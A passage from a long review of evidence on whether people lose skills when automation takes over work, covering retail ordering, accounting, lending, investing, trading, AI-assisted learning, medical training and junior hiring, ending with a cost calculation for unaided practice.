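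Alibaba's algorithms did best with slow-moving products such as toilet brushes. A single buyer had been responsible for sometimes thousands of products, and handing the slow-moving ones to the algorithms cut that number by 70%. At that stage, Alibaba still needed people to handle products with frequent promotions and price changes, and to talk to suppliers, who sometimes passed on inside information.

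Alibaba's newer system has since taken over replenishment for the other products. Xie and colleagues estimate that, in April 2025, it cut the time stock spent in warehouses by about one day for imported products and two for domestic ones, without increasing shortages. Columbia Business School puts the reduction in stock at about $50 million and the saving in capital costs at more than $1.8 million a year. But these comparisons are with Alibaba's older algorithms, so they don't show how well a good buyer would have done in 2025. Alibaba employees also helped write both papers.

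On the evidence overall, planners' judgement seems worth paying for mainly on new products, on the few products that earn most of the profit, and where the data are wrong or leave out something important. Elsewhere, most overrides waste time or lose money.

### Back to pen and paper

A company might still want people who can order without the system in case it fails. No published study seems to have measured planners' unaided skill before and after automation, so the closest evidence comes from companies that suddenly lost their systems.

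Marks and Spencer, the British food and clothing retailer, suffered a cyberattack around Easter 2025. It stopped taking online orders on 25 April and resumed them on 10 June. In May it told investors to expect the attack to reduce operating profit by about £300 million, before insurance and other savings. Food shelves were emptier than usual, and the company said working by hand had also raised its waste and delivery costs.

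United Natural Foods, the main distributor to the American grocery chain Whole Foods, discovered a cyberattack on 5 June 2025 and shut down its systems. It used manual workarounds until it restored electronic ordering and invoicing about three weeks later. The company estimated its lost sales at $350–400 million.

On 29 September 2025, a cyberattack on the brewer Asahi stopped computerised ordering and shipping across its Japanese businesses. Staff processed orders by hand, including some that came in by telephone and fax. Asahi's six breweries restarted within days, but electronic ordering resumed only in December, and the company didn't expect deliveries to return to normal until February 2026.

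None of these companies publicly blamed a lack of skill, though a company would have little reason to admit to one. At Asahi, brewing recovered long before ordering did, so the main limit was probably the number of orders that people could process by hand. United Natural Foods had lost the connection through which shops sent their orders, so even planners with perfect judgement couldn't have filled the orders that didn't arrive. Marks and Spencer is harder to interpret. It had empty shelves and extra waste at the same time, which means that food was going to the wrong places. Staff may have been out of practice, but even skilled staff could have made these mistakes if they couldn't see what each shop had sold.

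The number of decisions also seems to matter more than skill in whether people could take the work back. The retailer in the four-company study had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. If they had made every forecast by hand in a 40-hour week, they would have had 22 seconds for each. Alibaba typically reviews its stock every four or seven days. At one minute per decision, a weekly review of a million combinations would take more than 400 people working full time. Even if every buyer Alibaba had in 2020 were still there and still in practice, they probably couldn't take all that work back.

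### What can be inferred about planners' skill

The override studies mostly involved people who were still making decisions every week, so they can't show what happens to people who stop. In the classroom game, even the players with the least help saw a recommended order, so nobody had to come up with one unaided.

Research on other cognitive skills suggests that a planner who has approved every order the system proposed for several years will be less able to set orders unaided. The nearest direct case comes from accounting, where a firm withdrew its software and staff had to do the work themselves. For a single ordinary product, the loss is probably not very serious, because the arithmetic is simple and the classroom players improved on the formula's orders without years of practice.

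Knowledge of particular products and suppliers is probably harder to replace. A planner may know which supplier exaggerates what it can deliver, or which product sells out when the school year starts. Planners learn much of this by placing orders and dealing with the consequences, and a company that automates ordering may not notice this knowledge disappearing. It matters most when overrides seem to help, such as when a company is launching a new product or working with faulty data.

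A company that loses its automated system can't order everything by hand, so someone has to decide which products get attention and which get the same order as last week. At the spare-parts chain, the top fifth of products earned about 83% of the gross margin. A few planners who know those products well could protect much of a company's income during an outage, if they had recent sales and stock figures that the attack had not reached.

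## Can people take back accounting, lending and trading work?

The companies hit by cyberattacks in 2025 lost their sales and stock data along with their ordering systems, so nobody can tell how much lost skill mattered. A Finnish accounting firm is a clearer case because it still had its records when it deliberately switched off its software, and it found that its staff could no longer do the work. In lending and investment, most studies measure profits and defaults, and very few measure what people can do alone.

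### The firm that withdrew its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm with nearly 1,000 employees under the name AccComp. One of its units keeps the books of other companies. That work includes fixed-asset accounting, which spreads the cost of buildings, machines and vehicles over the years a company uses them.

A Finnish company can write off a different amount in its accounts than it reports for tax. Suppose it writes off €10,000 of a €100,000 machine in the first year's accounts, while the tax rules allow €25,000. An accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. If nobody does, the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace. The official rules give little practical guidance, so accountants mostly learn this by doing it.

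AccComp brought in a specialised program in 2008. Accountants entered what each asset had cost and how to depreciate it, and the program did the calculations and filled in the numbers on a copy of the tax form. In 2015 managers dropped the program because they wanted all the firm's accounting in one system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so staff had to do the work in Excel.

The researchers discovered the problem by accident in November 2016, while interviewing AccComp's staff about automation in general. By 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at AccComp, two at the company that supplied the program and one at the national association of accounting firms. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), their first report, drew on 18 interviews. It says AccComp had used the program for over a decade,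 but the later paper says seven years.

Staff no longer knew how to calculate and report some kinds of depreciation. They also failed to allocate the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, because they hadn't realised that the program had been doing it automatically. One accountant said that the people planning the new system had taken this for a "luxury feature" and left it out. According to the 2018 report, nobody made the allocations for two years. Clients and the tax office then began asking why the balance sheets didn't match, and AccComp had to call in the program's supplier to reconstruct the figures.

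To avoid losing this knowledge, AccComp had made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and teaching the others. But that accountant was unhappy about the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards.

The remaining staff taught themselves from the program's manual and the tax law. They looked up old client records in the program and copied its forms into Excel to work out how it had calculated its numbers. They also wrote their own manuals, and managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the program was withdrawn, their skills were clearly improving. This recovery depended on knowledge that survived in the supplier's consultants, the training courses and the old records, so a firm whose supplier had closed would have had a harder time.

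### How reliance weakened three habits

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with a diagram of causal loops, in which each change leads to others that eventually strengthen or weaken it. The diagram starts with the burden of doing the work by hand. People can reduce that burden by working attentively, which is slow at first but makes them better at the job, or by leaving the work to software, which helps immediately.

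Relying on software can lead people to rely on it more. The program hardly ever went wrong, so the accountants became complacent and paid less attention. Their skill declined, which would have made the work harder to do by hand and given them another reason to rely on the program. Managers, too, saw no need to enforce training, because work got done faster and nothing seemed wrong.

The accountants became less attentive in three ways. They stopped keeping track of what the program did with the figures they entered, which is part of what the paper calls activity awareness. They also stopped keeping up their competence, and one recalled tuning out in training sessions because the program would deal with any change in the rules. Finally, they stopped assessing the output, and sent the tax office reports that they hadn't examined but were legally responsible for. When the office asked questions,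 one accountant pasted in the program's suggested answers.

The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think having them available may even have encouraged reliance, because staff knew they could get an explanation if they needed one. A lender that adds explanations to its credit model therefore can't assume that its loan officers will learn from them.

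### What one case can prove

The case shows that professionals in an ordinary firm can lose the ability to do work they are responsible for, and that their managers may not notice until the software is gone. It can't show how often this happens. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and nobody had tested their skill before the program arrived. Tax rules also change every year, so some of what they didn't know may have been new rather than forgotten. According to the 2018 report, one accountant had never done this work before the program arrived, so hers is a case of never-skilling.

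The loops are a plausible explanation, but interviews about the past can't show that each link caused the next. Practising accountants found the diagram relevant to their work, which makes the explanation more credible but doesn't test it.

*The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment that includes the missing comparison group. Participants solved a series of logic puzzles. One group had predictions from a machine-learning system for the first half and then lost them without warning, while the other group worked alone throughout. People who had used the system learned less, and their degree of blind trust in it affected how far their performance dropped. But everyone was new to the puzzles, so this too is evidence of never-skilling. It supports the idea that reliance interferes with learning, but doesn't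 show that experienced accountants forget their skills.

### When lenders adjust the machine's answer

Evidence from lending is mostly about whether human judgement improves results. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) report an experiment with 428 companies that lend to their customers by selling goods on credit. All the companies used a platform that scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the companies a slider to raise or lower the limit and told them to use their "expertise and private information".

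Late payments fell 13% more among lenders with the slider than among the others. The gain came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Lenders with the slider took on worse risks when they were competing for a customer. Their orders also grew more, so they may have done this on purpose. The version published a year later, *Machine plus man* (2020), also reports lower credit risk and more orders.

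The experiment followed results for only two months. Lenders without the slider could also depart somewhat from the recommendations, so the experiment compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, not human decisions with a machine's.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared an algorithm with people in a randomised experiment on car loans. The loans the algorithm approved earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky, complex ones.

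That seems to contradict the common advice to automate the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people. But a case can be hard for different reasons. A complex loan may come with plenty of recorded facts, which an algorithm can combine better than a person. A small company with no public accounts leaves few records, and a supplier who has dealt with its owner may know something that isn't in the model's data. Lenders might do better to give people the cases with missing information, however simple they look.

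Loan officers can also help by noticing when a model's reasons don't fit together. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that these evaluators didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often than the others, but chose better moments to disagree. Human involvement reduced wrongful rejections without adding many bad loans. The benefit came from a small number of corrections, and evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

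### A lender that brought people back

One Chinese lender has taken the work back. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a company in Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and then an AI system made them alone until mid-2023. Regulators had capped the interest rate at 24%, so the company could no longer cover high risks by charging more. It also wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses, whose prospects are harder to judge from data. It therefore gave the final decision back to people, who now see the AI's recommendation and talk to each applicant online for about half an hour.

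The company hired experienced loan officers from other institutions instead of retraining its old staff. It therefore depended on other lenders having kept people in practice, like the free-riding firm in the model by Singh and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues compared the profit on 18,490 loans with what the company would have earned by following the AI. The loan officers' decisions earned an average of CNY 13,153 per loan, against an estimated CNY 12,109 for the AI's. Much of that gap arose because the officers approved larger loans. As a share of the money lent, the officers added only about 0.2%, and they reduced profit on about 43% of loans.

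Even the average gain is uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the AI's terms. The calculation assumes that borrowers would have been just as likely to default under those terms. This may understate the benefit of the AI's refusals, because officers approved many loans that it would have rejected, including some that were not repaid. When the researchers looked only at loans with little risk of default, they got similar results for what makes officers more or less useful.

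Loan officers added nearly half a percentage point more value, as a share of the amount lent, when their notes recorded something the AI was unlikely to know, such as a family's willingness to help with repayments. They added about one point less when they came from the same town as the borrower, and 0.7 points less when they were behind colleagues in the number of loans approved. The useful skill here seems to be finding things out in conversation, so an officer who can calculate a credit score by hand but never meets applicants might not be much use.

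The officers have enough time for this kind of work. They approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024, which comes to about 400 hours of meetings. Deciding without the AI's report would take longer, but it is much more feasible than setting a million stock orders by hand.

None of these studies tested whether loan officers had become worse at judging borrowers unaided. The best people to test may be the bank employees studied by Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, who used to set loan amounts and make the decisions but now leave both to an AI system. According to the University of Passau, which reports that the team interviewed 60 of them in 2019, they can't overrule the system but must justify its answer to the customer. They have lost much of their practice in deciding, and justifying a decision the system has already made is a poor substitute. The interviews covered how these employees saw their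 jobs and didn't measure what they could still do.

### Investors who use automated advice

Robo-advisers are automated services that recommend or manage an investment portfolio. Rossi and Utkus, in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, studied people who had managed their own money before joining a large American service. After joining, these investors paid lower fees, held more index funds and had a higher Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. Their portfolios improved, but the results don't show whether they could still have chosen a good one themselves.

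*Beyond Performance* comes closer to measuring skill. It studied investors who used a robo-adviser for some of their money and managed other accounts themselves. After they started using the service, their self-managed accounts became more diversified and showed fewer common mistakes. People who sign up might already be becoming more careful, but the improvement remained when the study used exposure to the service's advertising to help isolate its effect.

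These investors may simply have copied what they saw the service do. What they copied would still help them if the service closed, at least until markets changed enough to require a different portfolio. But many amateur investors have little skill to lose, so the study is weak evidence about a professional fund manager who hands over decisions after 20 years of making them.

People may also pay more attention when a service leaves them something to decide. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* describes employee savings plans at 770 firms, where more than 18,000 people took up a service that sends recommendations and alerts but leaves investors to act on them. Subscribers logged in more often and spent more time on the platform, whereas Acemoglu's investor studies less once she has good advice. However, the extra time on the platform doesn't necessarily mean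 that subscribers learned more about finance.

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, the paper behind that account, estimates that fully automatic rebalancing would have produced only slightly higher returns than leaving the decision to the investors. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) also found little sign of harm from human involvement when they compared advice from AI alone with advice from a banker and AI together at a large European savings bank. They looked for the harmful overrides by bankers that critics feared and didn't find them.

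Rebalancing is also easy to take back. Suppose an investor wants 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and now has £70,000 in shares and £40,000 in bonds. The total is £110,000, so the shares should be worth £66,000, and the investor has to move £4,000 into bonds. A few weeks' delay would rarely matter. Most people could learn to do this in an afternoon, though choosing the 60% target takes more judgement.

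### Why nobody can trade by hand fast enough

In fast trading, a firm can lose a fortune before anyone understands what went wrong. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The eighth still contained a function that the firm had stopped using years earlier, and new orders triggered it. The function kept buying and selling because it didn't track whether the orders had already been filled.

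Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm. The trades involved more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a team that stopped the system after five minutes would still have lost about $50 million.

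Even great skill at filling orders by hand would not have helped Knight's traders, but knowledge of the system did matter. Before the market opened, 97 automated emails had mentioned an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't act on them. Once trading began, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the old function run on those as well. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency.

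Bainbridge's rule that an automatic response is necessary when people can't act in time applies here. A control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it could have stopped the trading early. Staff would then need skill in judging whether it was safe to restart. That skill can fade too, and practising ordinary trades won't maintain it.

### What financial authorities have said

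Financial authorities have been more concerned about many firms making the same mistake than about individual employees losing skill. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. It also warned that trading systems could take similar positions and react the same way in a crisis, making price swings worse. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from the major economies, raised similar concerns about firms using the same models and depending on a few suppliers.

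Some authorities have also addressed staff expertise. In March 2025 the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body for market regulators, listed over-reliance on AI and a shortage of people able to oversee it among the risks in capital markets. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that would expect financial firms to have the skills and capacity to manage the AI they use. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, which oversees the country's financial regulators, called for stress tests of how firms might cope with a market shock caused by AI.

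None of these warnings and proposals measures how much skill bank staff have lost. But if every lender had to withdraw the same model at once, they couldn't all hire practised loan officers from other lenders, as the Chinese company did.

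## Do newcomers still learn the work?

The Chinese lender hired experienced loan officers who had started out at other firms and learned to judge borrowers there. Newcomers can miss that chance in two ways. A hospital may hire a trainee radiologist but give her software that marks every suspicious spot before she has looked for it. A bank may decide that its scoring model can replace trainees and stop hiring them. Experiments can test whether the radiologist learns less. The evidence on the effects of reduced hiring is mostly employment figures, which measure the number of jobs rather than skills.

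### Learning to code with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library none had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that would write the whole answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

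The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without the assistant had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though Trio was new to them. Experienced professionals can evidently fail to learn a new tool for the same reason as beginners.

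Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the 26 engineers with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | Engineers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
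| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 engineers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no AI, while the 12 in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, and the keenest learners may have asked the most questions, so we can't conclude from these averages that asking for explanations protects learning.

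### Pupils, puzzles and fractions

Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues tested this more directly in autumn 2023, in a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with an ordinary chatbot, another with a tutor version of the same AI that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, and a control group with textbooks alone.

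*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review by Fan (2026), reports the results. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems, then 17% worse in an exam without it. Pupils with the tutor version did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than the control group's. The safeguards seem to have prevented most of the harm, but the large gains in practice gave those pupils no clear advantage in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly misjudged how much they had learned.

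*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults. In each, some participants could use GPT-5 for a series of problems until the researchers removed it without warning. Everyone then worked alone on three more problems and could skip any of them.

In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. The comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the earlier problems, and weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment instead screened participants with an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank to 71% solved against 77%. The difference in skipping could have been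 due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used the AI answered 76% of the questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

In the second experiment, 61% of people with the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had started with similar scores, which makes it less likely that the people who asked for answers were worse at fractions to begin with.

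Fifteen minutes is too short a time for adults to forget fractions. The participants may instead have missed a warm-up, or found it irritating to work alone after having help. They also lost no money by giving up, because their pay didn't depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts. The experiments are better evidence that easy answers reduce effort than that they prevent people from learning a skill.

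If AI help displaces practice, it should displace more when it is cheaper. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested this with logic puzzles by randomly varying what participants paid for AI help. Participants asked for more help when it was cheap. From the unaided rounds at the start to those at the end, their average reward rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. The gains follow the expected order, but the differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

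Trials have found that using an AI assistant can either help or harm learning. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 people and supervised tests, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another trial, of 120 people, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test 45 days later.

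### How far this carries over to skilled work

A trainee doctor or credit analyst has years to learn, and a senior colleague may notice when she can't explain her answer. She could make up for an afternoon of relying too much on the software. But if she uses it that way every day, small losses could add up. Experiments that last an hour can't show whether trainees catch up or fall further behind.

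The results probably carry over best to systems that give a beginner the finished answer. A trainee planner who accepts a system's suggested order for 159 kettles has done as little of the thinking as an engineer who pastes in the assistant's code. Detection software in colonoscopy leaves the trainee much more to do, so it is closer to a tutor that gives hints.

Beginners also need to find out when they are wrong. In the fractions experiments, people who gave a wrong answer immediately saw the right one. A planner learns within days that the kettles have sold out, but a loan officer may wait years for a borrower to default. A trainee lender therefore depends more on hearing how somebody else reached a decision. Good explanations from a model might help, but AccComp's accountants had such explanations and rarely read them.

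AI may be more useful for teaching skills that people practise in conversation. In a trial of 968 people that Fan describes, participants practised responding with empathy, doing all the talking themselves while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The Chinese lender's officers did their most useful work in conversation, so new officers might benefit from similar practice, though nobody seems to have tested this with borrowers.

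### What happens to trainees in hospitals

Robotic surgery took work away from trainees before AI did. In an open operation, the surgeon needs an assistant, so a trainee does part of the work. A surgeon using a robot can do almost everything from a console while the trainee watches. Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn at work, spent two years observing both kinds of surgery at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. In his 2019 paper *Shadow Learning*, he reported that only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot. They did so partly by bending the rules: they specialised early, rehearsed on their own and operated with little supervision.

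The robot made no decisions, so these trainees lost practice only because the senior surgeon no longer needed their help. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, cite Beane's work as evidence that taking away beginners' tasks disrupts how a profession passes on its skills. The same could happen wherever software lets a senior person work alone.

Studies of trainees using AI have so far been more encouraging, but they are small. The Norwegian colonoscopy study by Pedersen and colleagues included seven less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 examinations. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. The lasting gain almost disappeared when the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

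These trainees didn't get worse, but they would be expected to improve over the average of about 17 months between the two unaided periods. Without a control group, it is unclear whether they should have improved more. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. At the Japanese centre, the doctors who were weaker at detection also neither improved nor declined when working unaided.

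In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six Polish doctors, three of whom had trained with detection software and three without. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the software-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The software-trained doctors also seem to have searched for about a minute longer, perhaps because the software's frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully, but search times were missing for 38% of examinations.

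The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Suppose doctors' true detection rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, whatever their training. The difference between two groups of three would then have a standard error of 5 × √(2/3), or about 4 points, before counting chance variation between patients. A gap of 5 points could easily arise because one group happened to include a better doctor. The study is a reason to doubt that training with software must produce doctors who are weak at detection, but it can't establish that such training is better.

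In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight radiology residents score the severity of lung damage on 150 chest X-rays, some with AI and some without. With AI, the residents made smaller errors and agreed with one another more. When the AI was badly wrong, their errors did not grow in step with its errors, so they weren't simply copying it. But the researchers never tested the residents without the AI afterwards, so the results show only that it helped while they were using it, as the ordinary chatbot did for the Turkish pupils.

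A smaller trial, described in the review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, did compare ways of teaching. Twelve residents learned to read breast ultrasound scans by studying alone, with diagnostic software or with an expert. They later averaged scores of 38, 52 and 54, respectively. Software might therefore be a good substitute where no expert has time to teach, though groups this small can differ a lot by chance.

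In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned dental students in Saudi Arabia to a one-hour lesson on spotting tooth decay in X-rays, with or without AI markings. The next day, 79 students judged 60 tooth surfaces unaided. The AI group got 27.7 right on average and the others 27.4. Both groups had done slightly better before the lesson. Since even the ordinary lesson produced no measurable improvement, the trial can hardly show whether AI helps or hinders teaching.

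How a system gives its advice may matter too. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) re-examines an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, who concluded that what 289 medical students learned depended on whether they got advice alone, advice with a confidence level, or feedback on every decision. However, the right answer was "positive" in every case used to measure this learning, so students who had only become more likely to answer "positive" would have looked as if they had learned to diagnose.

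### When nobody hires the trainee

A company can also end the training by leaving the post unfilled. Yu and Moon interviewed six senior software engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea in March 2026. They found that small bug fixes and routine coding, which companies used to give to beginners, now went to senior engineers working with AI. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks, and the students and graduates had not yet started work, so they couldn't describe what companies now teach new staff. The interviews suggest how beginners' work might disappear, but not how often this happens.

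Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Rost and Stephany (2026) note in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* that the study found no comparable gap among experienced workers. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners in particular.

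Figures from other countries are less clear. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Rost and Stephany cite a study of job advertisements in 110 economies, which found that vacancies fell more in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

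AI may not have caused all of the American gap either. Yu and Moon point out that entry-level employment in exposed jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. People can also do many of those jobs from home, and in one study that Rost and Stephany cite, the link between AI and junior hiring weakened once the researchers accounted for remote work. Companies may be less willing to hire beginners whom they can't train in person.

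In an experiment, Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Managers who read that the work needed judgement and knowledge of the context were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner than managers who read that it was standardised. The difference was 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Beginners often develop judgement by doing standardised work first, however, so the result is less reassuring for diagnosis and lending than it looks. A bank that automates its simple applications and keeps the difficult ones for people may find that no beginner is ready to handle the difficult ones.

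### Why fewer hires need not mean lost expertise

Lovett (2026), in another paper called *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, applies the argument about free-riding employers to entry-level jobs, but says the resulting loss of expertise across a profession is predicted, not observed. Employment figures can't confirm the prediction, because people take years to become experts and the profession may need fewer of them.

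Suppose a profession has 1,000 members who each work for 40 years, so it needs 25 recruits a year to stay the same size. If recruitment falls by 19%, to about 20 a year, the profession will still be about 95% of its old size after ten years and will eventually settle at 810 members. Whether 810 is too few depends on how much work AI has taken over. If the recruits still do the difficult cases, they may become as good as their predecessors. The damage would be much worse if hiring stopped, or if employers still hired 20 people a year but gave them only the machine's answers to approve.

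Steady hiring does not prove that people are learning. A hospital could take on as many trainees as ever and, 15 years later, have consultants who have never read a scan without software. *AI In Dental Education* holds training programmes responsible for this when they let students advance who can do the work only with AI.

A bank could check both possibilities by testing loan officers hired before and after it automated the simple cases. Both groups would need to assess the same past applications without the scoring model, and to take the test after the same number of years in the job. If the newer officers did as well as the earlier hires, the bank would only need to check whether it had enough of them.

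## Can competence be kept, and at what cost?

The most hopeful view is that people can delegate work to automated systems without losing their skill. Managers decide how much practice staff get, when staff see the machine's answer and whether anyone tests them without it, so skill atrophy depends on how the work is designed. For example, the Turkish pupils whose AI gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, a Boston Consulting Group study (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026), likewise calls the loss of skill across a company a "system design problem".

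Supporters of this view agree with Bainbridge that unused skills fade and that watching a machine doesn't maintain them, but they think employers can automate a task and still give people practice at it. Few employers do so yet. Of the 70 senior executives in the study by Goel and colleagues, only one in ten worked for a company with an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against skill loss, and a third said their company had never explicitly discussed it.

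Employers can choose from six main measures, but no published trial seems to show that any of them preserves professionals' unaided skill over years of working with AI.

| Measure | Who uses it | Evidence that it preserves skill | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular work without the system | Airlines, a few companies | Indirect: occasional practice slows skill loss | Worse results while the system is off |
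| Simulators and test cases | Airlines, breast screening | Indirect, mostly from aviation | Staff time, sometimes equipment |
| Unaided work before access | At least one hospital | None yet: a proposal | A slower start for beginners |
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Shell, for junior staff | None yet: it reduces some errors at the time | Time on every case |
| Planted errors | Airport security, some companies' training | None yet: it tests and rewards checking | Extra cases to check |
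| Sending people tasks for practice | No known user | None yet: a proposal | Some slower or worse work |

### Regular work without the system

The simplest measure is to switch the system off on some days or for some cases. Many airlines let pilots fly by hand in quiet conditions. Goel and colleagues describe an Indian bank that holds a session without AI on the first Friday of every month, and an American telecommunications company that is introducing a yearly three-day contest in which teams build prototypes without AI.

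The bank's staff spend their sessions on case studies, design exercises, teamwork reviews and industry briefings. This may maintain general habits of thinking, but a loan officer who discusses a case study once a month gets little practice at judging applications. The Boeing pilots flew for a living and still made serious mistakes when they had to navigate by radio beacon, so practice probably has to resemble the task that people may need to take over again.

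Nobody knows how much practice is enough to keep a skill. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their examinations without the software after it arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If that fall was real atrophy, working unaided one day in ten is unlikely to have prevented it. The Japanese doctors also worked without the software about half the time and did not get worse. In the model by Huang and Vishnoi, someone who always does 10% of the work unaided ends up with only about 5% of the maximum skill under the default settings. The model isn't calibrated to real people, but it is a reason not to assume that a little practice preserves most of a skill.

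### What one examination in ten would cost

Suppose doctors find an adenoma in 28% of patients unaided and 33% with AI, and their unaided rate would drop to 22% without practice. A clinic fully prevents this drop by having them do 10% of examinations with the software off. Let x be the share of examinations for which the software is unavailable anyway.

When the software is working, practice costs some detections. Of every 1,000 patients, 1,000(1 − x) come at such times. A tenth of them have an unaided examination, which is five points less likely to find an adenoma, so the clinic misses 5(1 − x) patients' adenomas. When the software is unavailable, practice helps, because doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients instead of 22%. That gains 60x. The two are equal when

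60x = 5(1 − x)

which gives x = 5/65, or about 7.7%. In detections alone, practice pays only if the software is unavailable for more than about 28 days a year. If it is unavailable 1% of the time, practice loses about five detections per 1,000 patients and gains fewer than one.

This is a strong argument for leaving the software on, but the calculation omits several things, including the practice that clinicians get during outages. If the clinic counted outages towards the 10%, it would need fewer planned unaided examinations, and the break-even point would fall to about 4.5%.

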